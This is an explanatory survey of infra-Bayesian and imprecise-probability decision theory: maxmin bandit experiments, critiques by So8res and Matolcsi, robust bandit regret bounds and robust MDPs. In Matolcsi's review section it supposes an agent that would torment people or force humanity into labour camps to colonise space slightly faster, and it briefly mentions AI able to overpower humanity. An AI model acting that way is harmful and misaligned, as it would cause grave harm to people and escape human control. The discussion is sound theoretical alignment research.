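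The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and the same choice every round. Most of the tests are bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms without knowing how often each one pays. As a check, Aryal and colleagues first gave the agent a single a-measure, which leaves no worst case to guard against. Its results on four bandits exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

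Aryal and colleagues then tested the agent on a bandit with real ambiguity. Each of two arms pays 1 or nothing, and an unknown mechanism resets the chance of a payout at every step. That chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent knows only these ranges. Arm 1 guarantees an average of only 0.3, against 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent always pulls arm 2, even if arm 1 keeps paying more. They defend this by arguing that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its chances once the agent switched.

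If the chances stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 per pull forever, compared with always pulling the better arm. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can do worse, because it loses 0.5 per pull when the chances are 0.3 and 0.8. Some of the Bayesian agents in this test always pull arm 1, because each starts out certain of one extreme combination of chances. A Bayesian that considered all the permitted combinations equally likely would also choose arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. They are right that the ranges alone don't give a Bayesian a prior, but the comparison mostly shows how dangerous it is to be certain without evidence.

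The maxmin rule doesn't minimise worst-case regret either. If nothing can predict its choices, an agent that pulls arm 1 with probability 3/8 loses at most about 0.19 per pull on average, by the same benchmark, but its guaranteed reward falls from 0.4 to about 0.36.

The other bandit can contain a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm occasionally makes the agent lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better, but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both. Some are greedy and choose the arm with the higher current expected value. Others use Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts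 as if it were true.

The regret in this table is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
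| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. Each such pull adds 9.6 to regret on average, so the median infra-Bayesian run in mostly risky worlds contains just one. In a safe world, each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4. A regret of 39.6 therefore means the agent pulled the poorer arm 99 times out of 100, earning about 0.3 per pull instead of 0.7. It never learns that the world is safe, because only pulls of the arm it avoids could provide the evidence.

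The result in risky worlds depends heavily on the Bayesian agent's prior. With these payoffs, avoiding the arm with the higher reward is worthwhile on average if the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A greedy Bayesian with a prior well above that, such as 50%, would also have been cautious. The one with a median regret of 609.6 started with a prior of 1% when the true chance was 99%. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids such disasters without estimating the risk, which is an advantage when nobody can estimate it. But a Bayesian does as well in risky worlds if its prior is above 4%, and much better in safe ones if its prior is below 4%.

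Aryal and colleagues also ran Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box, a possible $10 in the opaque one, and a predictor of varying accuracy. The agent took only the opaque box when accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, the best policy in each case. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so there was no ambiguity, and the run tests how the agent evaluates policies rather than how cautious it is.

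### Sir Percy and the choice of credal set

In both bandits, the experimenters decided what the agent should treat as ambiguous. In a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, the user So8res argues against the maxmin rule partly because someone has to make this decision. The series is based on a conversation with a defender of the rule, whom So8res calls Sir Percy.

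Sir Percy considers two bets on a coin that may be weighted. Each bet costs 50 cents. One pays $1.10 on heads, and the other pays $1.10 on tails. He can say only that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. At worst, either bet loses 6 cents on average, so he refuses each one when he considers it alone. He accepts the two together, because they cost $1 and are certain to pay $1.10. No single probability of heads leads to these choices, because any probability makes at least one of the bets favourable.

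So8res asks Sir Percy, "Why ain't you rich?" Sir Percy replies that he does better in the worst case and misses out only if someone withdraws one of the offers. So8res answers that many opportunities in life pass before another comes along. An infra-Bayesian agent evaluates whole policies, so it would accept the first bet if it knew that the second was coming. If it didn't know, it would refuse the first bet, giving up 5 cents on average if the coin was fair.

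In the final post, *Knightian uncertainty*, So8res argues that the maxmin rule isn't reliably cautious. In the example, an agent has one of two boxes, doesn't know which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B holds $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. Drawer A loses $1,000 ninety-nine times out of a hundred, but its rare prize is so large that, even in the worse box, the gamble is worth more than $2 on average. If utility is proportional to money, a maxmin agent assumes it has the worse box and opens drawer A. It assumes the worst about the box because it has no probabilities for which one it has, but it knows the odds of the gamble and so judges it by its average payoff.

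The example shows that ambiguity aversion can't replace risk aversion, but an agent can have both. So8res recommends that Bayesians express caution through their utilities, for instance by giving a $1,000 loss more weight than a $1,000 gain. A maxmin agent can do the same, and would then leave drawer A shut.

The objection that planning for the worst case is arbitrary is harder to answer. So8res regards all uncertainty as a limit on what the agent knows, and sees no reason to act as if the world will always resolve one part of it badly. Suppose a tennis match between two unequal players is over, and you don't know who won. Given your evidence, the right probability that either player won is 0 or 1, but you can't tell which. If your credal set runs from 0 to 1, you would refuse to bet on either player even at odds of a billion to one.

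This refusal is not very robust. As in the betting game with Omega, an agent with an unpredictable coin could accept the bet and let the coin choose its answer. Without a coin, the agent would accept as soon as its lowest probability for a player exceeded about one in a billion. A tiny change to the boundary of the credal set can therefore reverse the decision, so it matters a great deal who sets that boundary.

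*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) shows how to infer a credal set from several training sets whose underlying distributions differ, and proves limits on the errors of models that learn this way. A developer with records from ten hospitals, for example, could use the differences among them to judge how much an eleventh might differ. This method works for variation that the data already contains, but it gives little protection against an opponent who behaves normally until after deployment.

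*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues, against a standard view in economics, that Knightian uncertainty is real and not just a name for limited knowledge. It lists AI among the problems where such uncertainty may matter. Regulators who agree would still have to decide which outcomes have usable probabilities.

An infra-Bayesian agent can put weights on hypotheses with different credal sets, so its designer doesn't have to decide in advance how much of the world is unpredictable. The designer still has to supply a prior over those hypotheses, as a Bayesian would.

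### Can one dire hypothesis take over?

A commenter on Diffractor and Vanessa's 2020 introduction to infra-Bayesianism raised the example of an agent that always prepares for the worst and so spends its life preparing for a meteor strike. Whether the agent would do this depends on whether it gives the meteor hypothesis a weight.

Suppose the agent assigns 95% probability to a normal day and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including a meteor killing it. In the worst case under the second hypothesis, every action is worth zero, so that hypothesis doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. A hypothesis under which every action led to the best possible outcome wouldn't affect the choice either.

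The commenter objected that some actions, such as saying goodbye to one's family, still have value in a disaster. Suppose working is worth 1 on a normal day and 0 if the meteor comes, while saying goodbye is worth 0.5 on a normal day and 0.1 if the meteor comes.

| Action | Normal day | Meteor | Value with 95% and 5% weights | Value with no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
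| Say goodbye | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.1 |

Without weights, the agent says goodbye every day because the meteor might hit. Adding weights makes it go to work instead, and it would prepare for the meteor only if that took almost nothing away from a normal day, as a quick phone call to its parents would.

Another commenter wondered whether the agent should burn all available energy so that a hidden enemy couldn't use it. By the same arithmetic, the agent burns the energy only if the expected benefit, weighted by the probability of such an enemy, exceeds the expected loss in a normal world. Infra-Bayesian utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the enemy hypothesis can't outweigh the others through unlimited stakes. The prior still matters. If several hypotheses each predict doom unless the agent follows one exact sequence of steps, the agent follows the sequence for the hypothesis with the highest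 weight, as a Bayesian might.

Someone asked Kosoy why anybody would choose policies by their worst case when the worst case is always a fatal stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy gave a similar answer, that the agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open. A hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and once the agent learns that this hypothesis holds, it plans for a chance no higher than that limit.

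These replies work if the agent has suitable weights. In the trap bandit, it had no weights for the "safe" and "risky" hypotheses, and the risky one determined nearly every pull. Adding weights would have solved the problem, but it would also have made the agent one of the Bayesians in the table, since nothing else in that bandit was ambiguous.

### Matolcsi's review and the monotonicity principle

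David Matolcsi, who trained in pure mathematics, studied infra-Bayesianism for three and a half months in a research fellowship with Kosoy as mentor, and wrote a mostly critical review of it in 2023. Matolcsi praises the theory's handling of Newcomb's problem and accepts that it probably improves on classical learning theory when the true environment is not among the hypotheses, but is unsure by how much. Matolcsi also objects that the theory has many definitions and conjectures but few proved advantages over older models of ideal agents. Kosoy and others have since proved regret bounds, which partly answers this objection.

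Matolcsi also doubts that the first AI systems able to overpower humanity will resemble any ideal agent. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he got new evidence, but a precise theory of how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would not have helped British generals predict his movements. Kosoy hopes that people will eventually build powerful AI on principles they understand, or understand deep learning well enough to see which ideal it approximates. Matolcsi expects inscrutable training methods to produce powerful AI before either happens.

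The review also notes that infra-Bayesianism was not designed to handle traps, which are actions that do irreversible harm. An agent that can identify a trap only by taking the action may never try anything new. The trap bandit is a small example, although there the agent's caution comes from the missing weights.

The review's strongest objection concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory that Kosoy discussed on AXRP in 2022. Under physicalism, whether something exists depends on whether a certain computation is running anywhere in the universe. A person's experience counts as such a computation, so the agent's utility depends on which computations run. In the original version, utility must obey the monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never make things worse. This means the agent can value happiness but can't count suffering as worse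 than nothing.

Roughly speaking, an agent can make sure a computation runs by running it, but can hardly rule out that it runs somewhere else. So if the agent counted torture as bad, its worst case would already include torture somewhere out of sight, and preventing torture nearby would not improve that worst case.

Matolcsi points out that such an agent would agree to torment people for eons in return for an ice cream. Kosoy's best answer at the time was that the available universe is probably finite, so a region full of torment takes up space that could hold something good. Matolcsi found this too weak, because the agent could still put everyone on Earth in labour camps if that helped it to colonise space slightly faster. It might even create torture victims for the joy of rescuing them.

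The principle also conflicts with some proposed safety methods, such as AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge and one's gain is supposed to be the other's loss. If no computation can be bad for either system, then none can be good for either, because it would be bad for the other. The two therefore can't have opposed goals unless they are indifferent to everything.

Kosoy has called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and conceded that every known solution required accepting some strange philosophical claim. Kosoy still kept physicalism as a best guess at how an agent should reason about a world it is part of, and argued that working out the mathematics is usually a better way to make progress than philosophical debate.

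Two later posts disagree about how fundamental the problem is. Matolcsi's follow-up, *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, argues that infra-Bayesianism itself leads to the principle under some reasonable extra assumptions. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement, which it describes as the biggest limitation of the earlier version. Matolcsi's argument depends on the extra assumptions. An infra-Bayesian agent betting on an urn can count losing money as bad without difficulty, because it sees the result of each bet. The problem arises when the agent's utility depends on things it can never check, and any designer who combines such a utility with a worst-case rule should expect it.

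### Which odds can someone manipulate?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein defend ambiguity aversion only against opponents, including those who can't change the odds but know more about them. People who bet on horses or buy used cars are right to be wary, because it's often bad news that someone is offering the deal. A commenter under *Knightian uncertainty* gives the example of a coin that I toss and look at without showing you. You should think heads has a probability of one half, but you shouldn't offer to take either side of a bet with me.

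Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser's advice that investors compare their own knowledge with the other party's. He thinks investors are typically not cautious enough when the other side knows more and too cautious when both sides are equally ignorant. Warren Buffett says he has often profited from the second mistake. A credal set that simply reflects the agent's taste for caution doesn't distinguish the two situations. With game theory, the agent can distinguish them by using what the opponent knows and wants to work out how much caution is needed.

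Bayesians can be cautious for the same reasons. So8res points out that a Bayesian who learns that the world is hostile plays defensively, and can relax again if the evidence changes. The agent in the interval bandit can't relax, because its only hypothesis allows for hostility at every step.

By this standard, an agent is clearly right to be cautious in the betting game with Omega, and when hackers are probing an AI system for weaknesses. In the interval bandit, sticking to arm 2 is sensible if a competitor sets the chances, but if they depend on the weather, the agent should at least find out whether arm 1 pays more. In the trap bandit, chance picks the world before the run begins and nothing reacts to the agent, so by this standard the agent should use a prior. The standard also counts against designing Kosoy's traffic lights for the worst division of leisure trips, because the residents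 are unpredictable but aren't trying to cause a traffic jam.

Many of the environments that interest alignment researchers fall in between. Aryal and colleagues mention human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous car will behave, and users who adapt to a recommendation system. These people respond to the agent's policy, so the odds depend on it, but they aren't trying to harm the agent. Other drivers also want to avoid a crash, for example, and a car that planned for the worst they could physically do might never merge.

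The distinction between manipulable odds and all others also misses a problem for bounded agents. Nobody manipulates Gelb's coin with the doubling runs, yet it keeps misleading the learner. Al-Najjar and Weinstein could say that the learner needs a better prior. That would work for the coin, but an agent too small to represent its whole world has to leave part of it undescribed, even without an opponent.

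An agent's inability to describe part of its environment is not by itself a reason to judge that part by its worst case. A storm too complex to model, for example, has no tendency to produce the outcome that is worst for the agent. The worst-case (maxmin) rule must instead be justified by the guarantee it provides, which is most valuable when a mistake would be catastrophic or permanent. To decide whether that guarantee is worth the lost reward, a designer needs at least a rough estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

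## Can an agent with ambiguous hypotheses learn, and how much computation does it need?

The agent in the interval bandit knew the range of each arm's payouts from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Most agents would have to learn from experience which credal set describes their situation. Since 2024, Kosoy and two co-authors have proved that a learner can do this about as fast as an ordinary bandit learner if its hypotheses have a simple enough structure. Learning with a realistic amount of computation is harder, and their first efficient algorithm, from October 2026, covers a narrow case.

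### Robust bandits

Kosoy's thesis introduced the basic problem under the name "imprecise bandits", which later papers changed to "robust bandits". Each hypothesis *h* assigns to every arm *x* a credal set *h*(*x*) of distributions over outcomes. An adversary picks the true hypothesis *h*\* from a class that the learner knows, but doesn't reveal which one it is. Each of *T* rounds then has three steps:

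1. The learner pulls an arm *x*.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in *h*\*(*x*). Its choice can depend on the arm and on everything that has happened so far.
3. The learner sees an outcome *y* drawn from that distribution and earns *r*(*x*, *y*), where *r* is a known function.

The adversary need not be a real opponent. It stands for everything that the hypothesis leaves open. The learner's benchmark is the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis,

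V\* = max over *x* of min over *P* ∈ *h*\*(*x*) of E[*r*(*x*, *y*)],

and its regret is *T*V\* minus its expected total reward. The learner therefore competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a new 120-ball urn arrives each round. Every urn has the same unknown number of black balls, and the others can be red or yellow in any proportion. If 40 balls are black, betting on red-or-yellow gives the best guarantee. It wins two thirds of the time, so the benchmark over 3,000 rounds is 2,000 wins.

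Research on adversarial bandits usually compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight. If every urn had 80 yellow balls and no red ones, always betting on black-or-yellow would win all 3,000 rounds. A learner that always bet on red-or-yellow would then have a regret of about 1,000 against the best arm in hindsight, but about zero against the worst-case benchmark.

A learner that keeps up with the best arm in hindsight also keeps up with V\*, because the arm with the best guarantee is one of the arms available in hindsight and earns at least V\* per round on average. For a short list of arms, such as the bets on this urn, the standard algorithm Exp3 already does this, as Kosoy and Pathak point out, and it doesn't need credal sets.

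With infinitely many arms, algorithms like Exp3 need the reward to vary with the arm in some regular way. In Kosoy's traffic light example, this can fail because drivers may abruptly change their route when a red light exceeds a certain length. Robust bandits require only that the set of possible responses vary regularly with the arm. In exchange, Kosoy accepts what the thesis calls a "weaker notion of regret".

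By this standard, the agents in the interval and trap bandits have little or no regret, even when the arm they avoid would have yielded much more reward. However, Appel and Kosoy note that several hypotheses in the class can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret on all of them must do about as well as the most favourable true one allows. If the class for the urns also includes "none of the balls are red", and this is also true, a bet on black-or-yellow is certain to win, so the learner has to approach 3,000 wins. A designer can therefore make the learner less cautious by adding more specific hypotheses, but the learner then has more to learn.

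### The first learner and the general theory

The algorithm in Kosoy's thesis is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, picks the one with the highest guaranteed value, and finds the best arm for that hypothesis. It plays that arm repeatedly until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set substantially, then discards the hypotheses that fit badly. The learner loses nothing if the arm earns at least the guaranteed value, and any shortfall is evidence against the hypothesis.

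One of the thesis's examples is a doctor who adjusts a patient's doses every month. Two symptoms respond to the doses in a known way, apart from a few numbers that differ between patients. A third symptom follows no known pattern. The algorithm can learn the patient's numbers while planning for the worst behaviour of the third symptom.

Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than *Z*²√*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *Z* is the dimension of the hypothesis space, roughly the number of unknown quantities. The bound also depends on the number of constraints and on two geometric quantities, but not on the number of arms. One of the geometric quantities measures the angle at which a hypothesis's constraints cut the edge of the set of possible outcomes. If this angle is small, a slight error about the constraints can change the worst case a great deal.

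The thesis assumes that a hypothesis restricts only the expected outcome, and only through linear equations, such as "one third of the balls are black". This assumption does not cover the credal set *C* for the 120-ball urn as it stands, because limiting the red balls to between 30 and 50 takes inequalities. Kosoy shows that inequalities can make learning extremely slow. For one family of hypotheses, each close to a single inequality in *D* dimensions, every learner's regret must grow at least as fast as *T* to the power (*D* − 3)/(*D* − 1), which is an exponent of 0.9 when *D* is 21.

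Appel and Kosoy dropped the linear structure and asked which classes of credal-set hypotheses a learner can learn. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had developed for ordinary probabilistic hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much reward a learner may have to give up under hypotheses that its next action can't distinguish from its current forecast, to within a precision ε. With credal sets, the relevant distance measures only how far the forecast falls outside the set, so a forecast of 35 red balls doesn't count against a hypothesis that allows 30 to 50.

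If the coefficient shrinks like some power of ε, a learner that forecasts well enough has regret that grows like *T* raised to a power below 1, but no learner can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The theory is less exact about the rate. When the coefficient shrinks like √ε, for example, the best achievable regret lies between *T*^(1/2) and *T*^(3/4), not counting what forecasting adds.

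The forecasts come from a simulated prediction market, as in Kosoy's 2017 paper. Each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against the market's forecast whenever the forecast falls outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then profit indefinitely, so the forecasts can't stay far from the credal set of a true hypothesis for long.

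The market also needs a pessimist, who bets that rewards will fall short of the forecast. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 from an arm, the arm actually pays 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so that hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against it, and without the pessimist the learner would keep expecting too much. The pessimist profits from the error until the forecast comes down.

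For the linear bandits in the thesis, Appel and Kosoy reduced the bound's dependence on dimension from *Z*² to *Z*, which matches ordinary linear bandits. With 100 unknown quantities, that lowers the bound by a factor of about 100. But they did not address how long the computation would take.

### An efficient learner

Kosoy and Pathak found a version of the problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows only like a fixed power of the size of the problem and the number of rounds. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, which can have any number of dimensions, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis requires the expected outcome *m* of arm *x* to satisfy

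*Cm* + *Bx* + *d* = 0,

where the matrices *B* and *C* and the vector *d* are unknown. As in the thesis, the constraints must not come too close to merely touching the outcome ball.

The learner records what it knows as an ellipsoid in the space of combinations of arms and expected outcomes. It treats the combinations inside the ellipsoid as possible. The ellipsoid starts very small, so at first the learner considers few ways in which an arm could turn out badly. The simpler of the two algorithms works in blocks of *n* rounds:

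1. For each arm, find the expected outcomes that lie inside the ellipsoid.
2. If some arm has none, choose that arm. Otherwise, choose the arm with the highest worst-case reward over those outcomes.
3. Pull the chosen arm *n* times and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

In the urn example, a learner of this kind that had seen only black and yellow balls would bet on black-or-yellow. It wouldn't need to know that red balls were possible until some appeared, and it would then add red to the outcomes it planned for.

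Only about log *n* such surprises can occur, because each one increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor. Each adds at most about *n* to the regret. In the remaining blocks, the average outcome is one that the learner had allowed for, so its reward falls short of the benchmark only because of sampling error. That error is about 1/√*n* per round, or *T*/√*n* in total. Setting *n* to *T*^(2/3) balances the two contributions and gives a regret of about *T*^(2/3).

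The better algorithm considers every outcome when it scores an arm, but penalizes outcomes outside the ellipsoid more heavily the farther they are from the centre. If λ is the size of the penalty, a block ends as soon as the accumulated evidence against the current ellipsoid reaches a set level, rather than after a fixed number of rounds. A very surprising arm is therefore pulled only a few times before the block ends. Each of the roughly log *T* blocks adds about λ to the regret, and each round adds about 1/λ. Setting λ to √*T* gives regret of about √*T*. Over a million rounds, regret is roughly 10,000 with fixed blocks and 1,000 with this algorithm, ignoring constants and logarithms.

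No learner can improve on √*T* by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case that requires √*T*. Kosoy and Pathak proved the *T*^(2/3) result mostly themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √*T*.

The main computational difficulty is choosing the arm that maximises a quantity which is itself a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single problem with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the balls have. A method by Daniel Bienstock solves problems with a fixed number of such constraints in polynomial time.

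### Where efficient learning stops

Small changes to this setting make the problem NP-hard. A polynomial-time learner would then give fast algorithms for many problems that computer scientists believe have none.

| Change to the setting | Result |
|---|---|
| The arms form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle | Still efficient, using Exp3 on the corners |
| The arms form a general shape with flat faces, such as a cube | NP-hard |
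| The outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| The matrix *C* can vary with the arm | NP-hard |

The proofs rely on turning a fast learner into a fast planner. Someone who knows the true hypothesis can run the learner against a simulated worst-case adversary, then choose at random one of the arms it played. If the learner has low regret, that arm is probably close to the best. So whenever finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard, learning is hard too.

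For the simplex of outcomes, Kosoy and Pathak start from the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They construct a robust bandit whose best worst-case value is proportional to the square root of the maximum number of links, so anyone who could find a nearly optimal arm could work out that maximum.

The simplex case matters because probabilities over a finite list of outcomes always form a simplex, such as the triangle for the urn's three colours. Three colours are easy to handle, since the result concerns what happens as the number of outcomes grows. But a designer who describes the world with a long list of distinct outcomes can't rely on the efficient algorithm.

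Fast planning doesn't guarantee fast learning either. In another construction, each arm is a group of *k* points in a network, and each hypothesis is that all the points in one such group are linked to each other. An arm's reward is the share of pairs in its group that are linked. Planning is trivial because the best arm is the group named in the hypothesis. But the adversary can show the learner the entire network, unchanged, every round. The learner then has all the information it needs after the first round, yet to earn the full reward it has to find a fully linked group of *k* points, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

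### Priors over incomplete hypotheses

The bandit theorems hold for every hypothesis in a class and need no prior, but infra-Bayesian agents usually have one, which is a classical mixture of hypotheses. An agent's regret under one of these hypotheses is the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves under it, minus the worst-case value of the agent's policy. A class is learnable if the regret of some family of policies goes to zero under every hypothesis in the class as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future.

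An infra-Bayes optimal policy has the highest average worst-case value, weighted by the prior. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every hypothesis in it a positive weight, these optimal policies learn the class. The argument is the same as for ordinary Bayesian agents:

1. Some family of policies learns the class, so its average regret, weighted by the prior, goes to zero.
2. The optimal policy has the highest average value, so its average regret is at least as low.
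3. A hypothesis with weight *w* contributes *w* times its regret to the average. The regret under that hypothesis is therefore at most the average divided by *w*, which also goes to zero.

The guarantee is weaker for hypotheses the agent considers unlikely. For example, if a hypothesis has a weight of 1% and the average regret is 0.0001, the regret under that hypothesis is at most 0.01.

Kosoy argues that an agent can reasonably give one of these hypotheses a probability of 1% even if none of them fully describes the world, because the class probably contains a partial description of the truth. We could imagine a prior over complete descriptions of the world that favours simple ones but is impossible to compute with. If we replace each description with a manageable hypothesis that leaves out some of the detail, the weights carry over.

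A second answer treats the weights as priorities. Complex hypotheses take longer to learn, and usually no single regret bound covers hypotheses of unlimited complexity. Giving the complex hypotheses low weights allows higher regret under them. An agent that doesn't commit to definite weights can use a set of priors instead. Average regret and worst-case regret are both special cases of this approach.

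The second answer, which treats the weights as priorities, seems more secure. Partial hypotheses can overlap, as "one third of the balls are black" and "none of the balls are red" do, so their weights can't simply be the probabilities that each is true. The first answer avoids this problem by giving probabilities to the complete descriptions, but nobody can calculate those probabilities. If the weights are priorities, they only need to produce acceptable regret under the hypotheses that matter, though the designer still has to choose them.

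### Decisions with several steps

In a bandit, one round doesn't affect what is possible in the next. Reinforcement learning usually adds states, and a Markov decision process (MDP) gives the probabilities of the next state for each current state and action. In *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a supra-MDP replaces those probabilities with a credal set. Others call much the same thing a robust MDP. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot might have definite probabilities for how objects move but only a set of distributions for what people will do.

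A supra-MDP can also be a simplified version of an ordinary decision process. Suppose a robot's battery has 100 levels and its designer merges the top 50 into one state, "high". The probability of leaving that state on the next step depends on the exact level, which the simplified model doesn't record, so the model allows a range of probabilities. A guarantee for the simplified model also holds for the real battery. But if the range extends to 1, the robot has to plan as if its battery were always about to run low.

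When the number of steps is fixed, the agent can find an optimal policy by working backwards. With *M*(*s*, *a*) as the credal set for action *a* in state *s*, the value of a state with some steps left is

V(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *P* ∈ *M*(*s*, *a*) of E[reward + V(next state)].

This works because the adversary can choose a new distribution at every step, as with the economists' rectangular sets. A supra-MDP is therefore equivalent to a stochastic game in which two players with opposed interests move through a series of states. One player chooses actions, and the other chooses distributions from the credal sets.

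Learning is harder than planning because the credal sets are unknown. Appel and Kosoy treat an entire episode as one round of a bandit, in which the learner's arm is a policy and the outcome is everything that happens. For *T* episodes of *H* steps, with *S* states and *A* actions, they prove a regret of about

*H*√(*S*³*AT*)

against the best worst-case value, if the adversary can always hold the expected reward for an episode to 1. The benchmark is essential here. An earlier result on such games shows that regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

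The best previous bound grew like *T*^(2/3) but depended less on the number of states. With ten states, ten steps and four actions, the new bound is lower only after about 40 million episodes, if we put both on the same reward scale and ignore constants and logarithms. At that point, both allow an average shortfall of about 0.1 per episode. Neither bound is close to a practical guarantee, though both are worst-case limits and an actual learner might do much better.

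Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for this problem isn't computationally efficient. They mention a polynomial-time algorithm that learns zero-sum games with √*T* regret, but it requires the learner to see the opponent's moves. Here the opponent's move is the distribution that people's behaviour is drawn from, and a robot sees only the behaviour. Whether an efficient learner can achieve √*T* regret without seeing the distribution is an open question.

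### Beyond small and linear problems

These results weaken the realizability assumption but still require at least one hypothesis in the class to be true of the environment. A designer can always meet this requirement by including the hypothesis "anything can happen", but the resulting guarantee is usually worthless. The theorems also assume that each round or episode starts afresh, so their guarantees don't cover actions that do permanent damage.

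The prediction market shows why large hypothesis classes are a problem mainly for computation. Its error bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For a class of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, the term that depends on the size of the class is only about 70. But the algorithm has to track a separate bettor for each hypothesis, and no computer could track 2¹⁰⁰ bettors.

The regret bound for supra-MDPs counts every state separately, so the learner can't apply what it finds out about one state to similar ones. Practical systems use function approximation, in which a neural network or another flexible formula generalises from states it has seen to new ones. The linear bandits allow limited generalisation. Kosoy's thesis suggests extending the theory to non-linear measures of complexity, which ordinary bandit theory already has.

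Today's large AI models are even further from the theorems. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a network to improve its score, without listing hypotheses, assigning them credal sets or calculating a worst case. A trained model might still behave cautiously when the odds are unknown, but these regret bounds would apply to it only if someone showed that its training approximates one of the algorithms.

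## Do other agent models with imprecise probabilities have the same problems?

Other agent models that use sets of probabilities face the economists' trade-off. Robust Markov decision processes usually keep plans consistent by restricting the credal set. Agents that guard against the worst of their most plausible hypotheses can abandon their plans, sometimes for reasons unrelated to ambiguity aversion. An agent that permits every option not clearly worse than another can always carry out a good plan, but its preferences don't require it to.

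### Robust Markov decision processes

In a robust MDP, as in the supra-MDPs of infra-Bayesian theory, the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and plans for the worst case. Engineers wanted such models because the best policy can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which people often estimate badly (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*).

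The set is rectangular if an adversary could choose the transitions out of each state independently of those out of every other state. This is Epstein and Schneider's condition applied to states. Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) builds its theory on their work and on Gilboa and Schmeidler's. But engineers had used such sets long before economists named the condition. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the field to a 1973 paper whose sets were rectangular.

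Rectangularity lets the agent work backwards, finding the worst case one state at a time. An earlier paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003), used relative entropy to limit how far the true probabilities could be from the estimates. Its robust algorithm had the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one, so robustness required practically no extra computing.

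It does make the agent more pessimistic. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent goes north or south depending on a fair coin flip. In the north, it receives 1 with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise nothing. In the south, it can either play safe and receive nothing, or gamble, winning 1 with probability *p* and losing 1 otherwise. The agent knows only that *p* is between 0 and 1 and is the same in both places.

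| Plan for the south | Value of whole plan if *p* = 0 | Value if *p* = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gamble half the time | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The best plan is to gamble half the time, because a high *p* hurts in the north and helps in the south. Once the agent is in the south, however, gains in the north can no longer offset losses from a low *p*. Gambling half the time now has a worst case of −1/2, so the agent plays safe, abandoning its plan as the maxmin agent did with the urn. Grand-Clément uses the example to show that the best policy can depend on where the agent starts, and doesn't discuss changes of plan. Making the coin toss part of the decision turns this dependence into a change of plan.

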